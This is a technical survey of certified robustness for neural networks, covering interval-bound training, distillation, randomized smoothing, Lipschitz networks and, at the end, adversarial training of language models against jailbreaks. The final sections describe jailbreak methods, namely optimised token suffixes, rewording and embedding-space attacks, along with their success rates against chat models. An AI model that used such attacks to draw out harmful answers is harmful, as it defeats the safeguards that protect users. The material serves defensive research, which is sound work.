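Some of the older methods had been badly tuned. In *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP reached 67.6% clean accuracy and 57.1% certified accuracy at 2/255. The wider search raised these to 76.3% and 60.9%. One reason is that researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss. In the new search at 2/255, the IBP network with the highest clean accuracy ended training with a weight of about 0.89 on the clean loss, and the one with the highest certified accuracy ended with about 0.18.

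#### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings based on test-set results, which makes the final scores too high. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main comparison, to match earlier work, then repeated the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They see this as evidence that published results are substantially inflated, though part of the drop could come from having fewer images to train on.

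The search also trained each candidate only once, so a candidate could reach the front by luck. Kaulen and colleagues trained the methods three times, found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, and disregard differences smaller than that. By this standard, most differences in certified accuracy between methods at 8/255 are negligible.

Verification also takes a long time. Checking SABR's front at 2/255 took about 1,585 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 227 hours and left nearly the same networks on the front, though their certified accuracies were a little lower.

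### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, both on clean images and under attack, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Two papers from 2026 test whether distillation can transfer some of that accuracy to a certified network. The certified network is the "student", which learns to imitate a trained "teacher", in this case an adversarially trained network.

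#### Copying the teacher's features

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a student network to match the values in its teacher's last hidden layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation penalty to the CC-IBP loss. It mixes each student feature's value at the attacked point with that feature's interval bounds, using the same α as the main loss. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the farther end of the mixed interval.

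Suppose a feature is 1.0 in the teacher and 0.8 in the student under attack, and the student's interval bounds are 0.2 and 1.6. At α = 0.5, the mixed interval runs from 0.5 to 1.2. Its farther end is 0.5 from the teacher's value, so the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25. At α = 0, only the attacked value counts and the penalty is 0.04. At α = 1, only the interval bounds count and the penalty is 0.64.

The table shows the change from CC-IBP to CC-Dist, averaged over six runs, in percent. ImageNet64 is a version of ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide.

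| Dataset and radius | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8 → 81.6 | 69.0 → 70.6 | 63.5 → 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1 → 55.2 | 36.1 → 36.4 | 34.9 → 35.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3 → 43.9 | 30.0 → 32.3 | 26.5 → 27.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.4 → 28.6 | 16.8 → 18.4 | 13.6 → 14.1 |

Certified accuracy improves by about one point or less, and at 8/255 the gain is well within the margin of error. Clean accuracy improves more. De Palma tuned on the evaluation data too, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

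The teacher's robustness does affect the student's certified accuracy. With an ordinarily trained teacher, the student at 2/255 had nearly the same clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.5%, lower than with no teacher. But a more robust teacher doesn't always help. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a teacher with a different design that scored about 4 points higher under PGD, and the student's certified accuracy dropped from 27.4% to 26.1%.

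#### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Melis and colleagues use a simpler loss in their method, AD-CERT:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + α · (bound loss)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student is trained to match, on the attacked image x′, the teacher's probabilities for the clean image x. If the teacher gives cat 90% and dog 10%, the student's logit for cat should exceed its logit for dog by log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Ordinary adversarial training sets no such finite target, because the cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap in favour of the correct class grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with the bounds.

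The table compares their teachers with the students, in percent.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher: clean | Teacher: AutoAttack | Student: clean | Student: AutoAttack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
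| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

For the students, accuracy under attack is close to certified accuracy. The largest gap is 3.3 points, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and the gap on MNIST at ε = 0.1 is 0.02 points. Each image in the gap is either a violation that AutoAttack missed or a robust image that the verifier could not certify, so there are few of either.

The teachers' certified accuracy is much less certain. Melis and colleagues put it at about zero because α,β-CROWN proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Even if those ten images had been chosen at random, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that the verifier can prove fewer than 26% of images robust in that time. De Palma checked 500 images per teacher and proved 1.2% robust on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255 and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. The verifier may have run out of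 time on many of the rest.

Melis and colleagues also compared the two distillation methods using the *CTBENCH* library for both. They measured a certified accuracy at 2/255 of 65.2% for AD-CERT and 59.8% for CC-Dist, which they present as a gain of up to 5.4 points. But De Palma had reported 64.6% for CC-Dist at the same radius. The comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT and a different teacher from De Palma's, which may have lowered CC-Dist's result. In each paper's own best results, AD-CERT is about half a point higher than CC-Dist in certified accuracy and more than two points lower in clean accuracy.

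So distillation carries over some of the teacher's accuracy, but certified training still determines the student's certified accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.8% certified accuracy over three runs, compared with 35.1% for MTL-IBP without a teacher. MTL-IBP's results varied by more than that difference.

### How far proofs lag behind attacks

The large vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 75%, and its clean accuracy is about 96%. AD-CERT's student has a certified accuracy of 35.8% and a clean accuracy of 53.7%. SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.4%.

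Most of the 39-point gap between the transformer and the student reflects differences in network size and training, rather than the difference between attacks and proofs. The student's teacher has the same CNN7 design and scores 42.0% under AutoAttack, only about 6 points above the student's certified accuracy. The other 33 points separate the teacher, a small network trained on the original images, from the transformer, which is much larger and was trained for far longer with generated images. Certification lowers clean accuracy more, leaving the student almost 20 points below its teacher of the same size.

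The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is smaller at 2/255. Every perturbation allowed at this radius is also allowed at 8/255, so the transformer should also resist attacks on at least about 75% of the images at 2/255. The best certified accuracy at this radius is 65%.

### Bounds on the loss of a logical constraint

All these methods train for classification robustness, but the same arithmetic can bound a DL2 loss. An upper bound on a − b gives an upper bound on the loss of a ≤ b. DL2 adds non-negative losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or", so increasing one part's loss never decreases the combined loss. Upper bounds on the parts therefore give an upper bound on the loss of the whole formula. If that bound is zero, the formula holds for every input in the region, not just at the point an attack finds.

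Under one ACAS Xu rule, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. If interval bounds show that "strong left" scores at least 0.3 higher than "clear of conflict" everywhere in the rule's box, that comparison has a loss of zero. The product of the comparison losses is then also zero, and the rule is proved.

The "or" can also make the bound too strict. Suppose "strong left" beats "clear of conflict" in one half of the box and "strong right" beats it in the other half. The rule holds throughout the box, but neither comparison does, so both limits and their product are positive. Training on this bound would push the network to prefer the same alternative throughout the box, which the rule doesn't require. Bounding each half separately would avoid this but take more computation.

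## Guarantees from added noise and from limited sensitivity

Verifiers and interval bounds have to track a perturbation set through every layer of a network, which is too slow or too imprecise for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and counting its predictions on noisy copies of an image. Lipschitz-limited networks avoid it because they are designed so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Both methods mainly give guarantees for L2 distance, so the radii in this section are L2 unless L∞ is mentioned.

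### Voting over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image, g runs f on many copies of it, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the most common label.

Suppose f gives the winning class A on a share pA of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up B on a share pB. Then g gives the same answer at every point within

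R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. Class A loses the most votes if f answers A only in the region that the cloud is moving away from, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) For A to have a share pA, that boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of the image. The attack brings the image closer to it by ‖δ‖, so A keeps a share of at least

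Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

By the same reasoning, B's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as its minimum share is larger than B's maximum share, which is true when ‖δ‖ is less than R. In the example, the worst attack of length 0.64 brings both classes to 50%.

The proof holds for f of any size or design. The radius is the largest that pA and pB alone can guarantee, because for any longer δ there is some classifier with the same vote shares whose answer changes.

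The linear score with 784 weights has this kind of flat boundary. The image has a margin of 0.2 and the weights have an L2 length of 0.28, so the boundary is 0.2/0.28 = 0.71 from the image. With σ = 0.5, about 92% of noisy copies keep their label, and the formula gives a radius of 0.71, which equals the true distance. The noise has a typical length of 14, about 20 times the certified radius.

### What 100,000 samples can certify

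Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as A.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get label A.
3. Compute a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, use 1 − pA for pB, which gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step assumes that all the remaining votes go to one other class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula can certify an image even when pA is below 1/2. With vote shares of 0.45 and 0.20 for the top two classes and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18, while the simplified rule abstains.

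The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all n noisy copies get label A, the lower limit on pA is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed failure probability, just as for n random tests that find no failures. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this limit is 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Certifying 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

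The noise therefore has to be large. With σ = 0.058, the 784-weight score would classify practically every noisy copy the same way, but 100,000 samples would certify a radius of only 0.22. With σ = 0.5, the same number of samples would certify about 0.70. But on real images, more noise also hides more of the detail the network uses to classify them.

The certificate applies only to the vote, so the network f can still misclassify a slightly altered image when it runs on its own. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about ten in 10,000 could be false.

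Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions by using a perturbation slightly shorter than R to bring the vote close to a tie.

### Better networks for the vote

The network has to recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with ordinary noise augmentation at the same σ. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues added adversarial training. Their attack searches for a point x′ whose noisy copies have a low average probability of the true class, and the network then trains on noisy copies of x′.

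An earlier attack averaged the losses instead of the probabilities and worked poorly. Suppose the true class has a probability of 1 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. Lowering the 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the average loss, from 2.3 to 4.6, but barely changes the vote, because the network already misclassified that copy. The loss computed from the average probability rises only from 0.68 to 0.69, so the new attack puts little weight on that copy. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network, which doesn't take the vote into account, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

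Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, needed no new training. They used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps, but a single step worked better here. They argue that repeated steps add new noise and make the model fill in uncertain details, which can change what the picture shows.

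The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Adversarial training of the vote (Salman and colleagues) | 56 | 37 | 27 | 20 |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The denoiser helps most at small radii. At radius 3.0, the best earlier method in the paper's comparison reached 23.4%, 10 points more than the denoiser (7 according to the paper's text). Sampling may explain part of this difference. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per ImageNet photograph, and with that many copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.2σ at the usual failure probability. Their highest noise level was σ = 1, so certifying a radius of 3.0 required an almost unanimous vote.

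Denoised images also differ slightly from the photographs the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the cases where this difference harms its performance most, and reports the best results so far for smoothing with diffusion denoisers.

Standard smoothing has to use the same noise level σ for every image, although some images tolerate much more noise than others. Choosing σ separately for each image would invalidate the proof if an attacker's change to the image could also change σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. The method chooses σ with a second smoothed classifier, whose output is also certified. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities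 are added together. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, the relative gain in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. Classifying an image takes about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) cites other versions of smoothing that certify object detectors, image segmentation, and robustness to image transformations or to changes in a few pixels.

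### The average certified radius favours easy images

Many papers on smoothing report the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as having a radius of zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found that seven of 13 conference papers claimed a new record on this metric alone.

Suppose a test set has equally many cats and dogs, and σ = 1. A classifier that always answers "cat" gets a radius of 3.8 on every cat and zero on every dog, for an average of 1.9. A second classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its vote is always correct, but its average radius is only about 1.3. The first classifier's average can grow without limit as the number of noisy copies per image increases.

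The formula has this effect because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the score as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues therefore tried training that dropped the hard images and concentrated on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average radius rose from 0.562 with plain noise augmentation to 0.760, slightly above the previous record of 0.757. The vote's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

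The earlier progress still has value, since the share of images certified at radius 1.5 also rose, from 9.4% to 29.0%. But the average doesn't show which images did worse as it rose. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, along with the distribution of pA over the test images.

### The dimension barrier for L∞

An L2 ball of radius R contains every L∞ perturbation of size up to R/√d, where d is the number of pixel values, so an L2 guarantee can be converted into an L∞ guarantee. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes the best L∞ guarantees from smoothing to this conversion.

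For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so certifying an image at an L2 radius of 0.43 also certifies it at an L∞ radius of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 after fine-tuning the classifier, so at least that many are certified at an L∞ radius of 2/255. The distilled AD-CERT network, trained with interval bounds, had a certified accuracy of 65.1% at the same L∞ radius. Clean accuracy was 91.2% for the smoothed classifier and 79.2% for AD-CERT, but the smoothed classifier had the advantage of pretraining on outside images.

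At 8/255 the required L2 radius is 1.74. The best networks of Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 25% at 1.75, well below AD-CERT's 35.8%. For full-size ImageNet photographs, √d is 388, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ radius of a third of one of the 255 brightness steps.

Other kinds of noise can't remove this obstacle. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that, whatever the noise distribution, certifying an L∞ radius ε requires the typical noise on almost every pixel to grow in proportion to ε√d. For ε = 8/255 on ImageNet, ε√d is about 12 times the full pixel range, though the noise required also depends on a constant and on the lead in the vote. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that Gaussian noise has essentially the best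 possible dependence on d.

These results apply to guarantees that must hold for every base classifier, so a method that uses more information about the network might do better. Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels could allow a σ four times as large. Both R and √d would then be four times as large, so the L∞ radius would stay the same instead of shrinking.

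### Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

The proof for smoothing shows that Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Getting this Lipschitz property from an arbitrary network requires sampling. If a network's own layers limit its sensitivity, one ordinary forward pass is enough for a certificate.

Suppose the vector of logits moves by at most L times the distance that the input moves. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius as

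margin / (√2 · L)

where the margin is the lead of the highest logit over the second highest. The √2 appears because the worst movement of length D lowers one logit by D/√2 and raises the other by D/√2, which closes the gap by √2 · D. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.35. For L∞ distance the divisor is 2L, with L also measured in L∞, as Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, note.

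For an ordinary ReLU network, the product of the layers' largest stretches is a valid L, but it is usually far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a vector tenfold, so the product is 100, but the two layers cancel out and the true L is 1. For AlexNet, the product is about 790,000, so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009.

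A better estimate of L would help only so much, because ordinary networks are in fact sensitive to small changes in their input. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which a standard network has a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. A Lipschitz-limited network has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

### Building layers that don't stretch

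Most Lipschitz-limited networks use layers with a constant of 1, so the product of the constants across the network is also 1. Orthogonal matrices are best for this. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so the product bound isn't inflated by one layer stretching a vector and a later layer shrinking it back.

Training must keep the matrices orthogonal while it changes them. One way is to train free numbers and compute the matrix from them. For a 2 × 2 layer, the free number can be an angle a, and the matrix

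(cos a, −sin a; sin a, cos a)

is a rotation for every a. Similar formulas exist for larger matrices. Another way is to update the matrix itself by multiplying it with a small rotation at each training step, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, do. They compute the rotation approximately to save time, then replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

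The other parts of the network need changes too. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it can erase differences between them by setting all negative values to zero. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the others unchanged. Convolutions are harder to replace. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that preserves all distances can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign, so LipNeXt mixes information between positions by shifting features. Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

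Even with a limited L, small margins certify only a small radius. Certifying a radius of 36/255 (0.14) with L = 1 requires a margin of 0.2, so training can subtract 0.2 from the true class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is then low only if the true class's original logit exceeds every other logit by more than 0.2. The network can't reach this margin by multiplying all its logits by 10, because that would also multiply L by 10.

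### Current L2 results

The table shows the best results of Hu and colleagues, in percent. The CIFAR networks also trained on generated images.

| Dataset | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

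The ImageNet network has two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues say its certified accuracy is 3 points above earlier work, but their table includes BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network that reached 40.7% with generated images. The improvement is clearer at radius 1, where a separately trained network raised certified accuracy from 14.2% to 22.4%.

Smoothing still certifies far more images at that radius. Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of ImageNet images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 77.1%. On CIFAR-10 they certified 65.5% at radius 0.5, compared with the Lipschitz network's 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. But a Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error and takes one run of the network, while smoothing takes 10,000 or 100,000.

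The guarantee also depends on computing L correctly. A common method estimates the most a layer can stretch a vector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's matrix. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test that exploited flaws in the reference program for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though the network had adversarial examples within that distance.

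### Why a penalty at attacked points gives no certificate

DL2's Lipschitz constraint also discourages sensitivity, and it made more robustness provable in experiments by Casadio and colleagues. But it compares each training image only with the point that an attack found, so it gives no value of L for the formula, and a verifier still has to check each test image separately.

By contrast, a penalty on the weights can give a guarantee that holds for every input, even if the penalty works imperfectly. An early method, Parseval networks, penalised each matrix for not being orthogonal. According to Brau and colleagues, this gives matrices that are only close to orthogonal, so L = 1 isn't guaranteed. But an engineer can measure how much the finished matrices stretch vectors. If each of 32 layers stretches them by a factor of at most 1.02, the whole network has L ≤ 1.02³² ≈ 1.9, and the certified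 radius is about half as large as with L = 1.

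## Text and language models

Every guarantee described so far depends on a distance between inputs. Changing a pixel by 0.01 still leaves a valid image, and a program can compute the distance between the original and the changed image. Text can't change by such small amounts because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, there is no token one per cent of the way from "robot" to "person".

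Networks convert text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a token or a whole sentence, ideally with similar meanings close together. Almost no point in a ball of radius ε around an embedding is itself the embedding of any text. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* notes that the ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence, so a robustness proof for that ball could be correct but useless.

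There is also no formula for whether two texts mean the same thing. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are two ways to ask the same thing and share only the word "a". Engineers therefore define the perturbation set of a text by listing permitted edits, such as typos, synonyms or rephrasings, and hope that these edits preserve the meaning.

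### Typos, paraphrases and translations as training data

Augmentation is the easiest of the three methods to transfer to text. A program can swap letters, drop or repeat words, paraphrase the text with a language model, or translate it. As with images, some changes alter the correct label. For example, adding "no" turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tested augmentation on two safety-related tasks. The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 questions, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The medical dataset has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 others. Augmentation hardly changed accuracy on unaltered test questions. On the robot data, accuracy was 93.6% without augmentation, 93.2% with typos and 94.6% with word-level changes. On the medical data, typos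 and rephrasings each lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Training on paraphrases has a clearer effect on chat models that should refuse harmful requests. *MixAT* (2025) fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, to refuse reworded harmful requests. Rewording then drew a harmful answer for 2.5% of test requests, down from 87.5%. But attacks that append a string of tokens found by automated search still worked on 55% of requests, down from 85%, and at least one of the tested attacks worked on 77.5% of requests. As with corrupted images, augmentation protected mainly against changes similar to those in training.

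Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that even adversarially trained models may answer a harmful request if it is translated or reworded, because the training prompts contained nothing similar. Adding translated prompts to the training data should help with the languages they cover, but there is little reason to expect it to protect against attacks that use optimised strings of tokens.

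### Boxes around paraphrases

To verify a text classifier, Casadio and colleagues replace the ball with a box fitted to a group of paraphrases:

1. Generate several variants of a sentence.
2. Convert the original and its variants into embeddings, here lists of 30 numbers.
3. For each of the 30 coordinates, take the lowest and highest value in the group as the limits of the box.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box.

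They also rotate the coordinates before drawing the box. Suppose three embeddings are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The box around them has an area of 4 and is mostly empty, but rotating the axes so that one runs along the diagonal shrinks the box to a line.

The table compares these boxes with cubes of a fixed radius. The first two figures are the percentages of regions that a verifier proved, before and after adversarial training on that type of region. The last figure is the percentage of automatically generated variants that fall inside any region, proved or not. The results for the smallest cubes come from ERAN, a verifier that relies on bounds, and the others come from Marabou.

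| Data and region | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, adversarial training | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 88.7 | 98.2 | 2.0 |
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 1.8 | 18.5 | 38.5 |
| Robot, boxes around word-level variants | 11.7 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 97.9 | 99.6 | 0.1 |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 38.0 | 62.6 | 28.5 |
| Medical, boxes around rephrasings | 61.6 | 82.2 | 28.7 |

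The smallest cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost no variants (10 of 11,209 on the medical data). The boxes around word-level variants have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, yet Marabou verified far more of them. They also contained more variants than the larger cubes, though barely more on the medical data. The shape of a region therefore matters as well as its size.

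The adversarial training uses PGD inside each region, with a separate step size for each coordinate because a box's sides differ in length. Augmentation was much less useful for verification than adversarial training. Adding rephrasings to the medical training data lowered the share of rephrasing boxes that were verified from 61.6% to 38.2%. On the robot data, results with Marabou after augmentation were mixed, although Casadio and colleagues write that augmentation reduces the verified share.

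Some of the unproved boxes were robust. On the best medical network, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the boxes, six points more than Marabou. (The paper elsewhere credits Marabou with the higher share.)

#### Sentences that don't belong in the box

A proof that every point in the box gets the same class does not guarantee that every sentence in the box belongs to that class. Casadio and colleagues checked for such mistakes by generating variants of sentences from the opposite class and testing whether any fell inside a verified box. This happened in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes on the robot data and in none on the medical data. One variant that fell inside a box was "You a chump", generated from "Are you a chump?".

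That count leaves out a more common error, bad paraphrasing. Asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", the language model Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. Two people each checked 50 Vicuna rephrasings from the robot data and judged the label wrong in 20% and 24% of cases. A box drawn around five such rephrasings would contain about one mislabelled sentence on average, and a successful proof would guarantee that the network misclassifies it.

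Boxes also miss genuine paraphrases, and it is hard to tell how many. In a later experiment with typos, word changes and Vicuna rephrasings, Marabou proved 21.9% of the robot boxes and 73.5% of the medical ones. Casadio and colleagues report that the proved boxes contained 21.7% and 70.6% of the variants. The paper's definitions suggest that these variants were the same ones used to draw the boxes, which would explain why the two pairs of percentages are close. If so, the figures are weak evidence of how many new paraphrases the proved boxes would contain.

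The verified classifier has one hidden layer of 128 units. The proof does not cover the model that produces the embeddings, which has 22 million parameters. With embeddings from a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the proved shares were only 11.6% and 24.9%. Casadio and colleagues suggest using such a classifier as a filter in front of a chatbot, to send questions about the chatbot's identity or about medicine to a system with fixed answers. The guarantee would cover only the filter, and only for questions whose embeddings fall in a proved box.

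### Perturbing embeddings instead of searching for words

Adversarial training of large language models mostly aims to make them refuse harmful requests, even when an attacker rewords the request, wraps it in other text or appends tokens. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. This goal differs from image robustness because the model should avoid harmful output for any prompt, including those that look nothing like the original.

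Searching for the worst prompt takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in an embedding, but replacing a token changes the embedding by a large amount, so the search has to test many candidates. R2D2, an early method that trained on prompts found by such searches, needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each attack.

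Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search by changing the embeddings directly. Their attack takes ten gradient steps and may move each token's embedding by 5–10% of the average embedding's length. The result usually corresponds to no text. Training then minimises

−log p(refusal | perturbed request) + log p(harmful answer | perturbed request) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

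The first two terms train the model to refuse under attack. The last term keeps it from refusing everything, a role similar to that of the prediction loss in DL2. Each attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, and the whole training run needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea further inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), PGD perturbs the internal activations within an L2 limit. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the saving in computation as a main reason newer methods still work this way.

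#### Why would this help against real prompts?

The evidence is mostly experimental. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a token search. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this correlation from only four models.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a much simpler model than an LLM, a linear transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper bound on its error under attack that falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. But for a fixed embedding matrix, a larger radius also shrinks the model's predictions towards zero, so the theorem doesn't show that a model trained with a large radius is still useful.

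### Fewer harmful answers, less helpful models

Fu and Wang also trained six open chat models with embedding perturbations and tested them on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the change from the original model, in percent. The last column is a helpfulness score, which measures how often a judge model chose the answers over those of an older model.

| Model | Success of token search | Success of rewriting by another model | Helpfulness |
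|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

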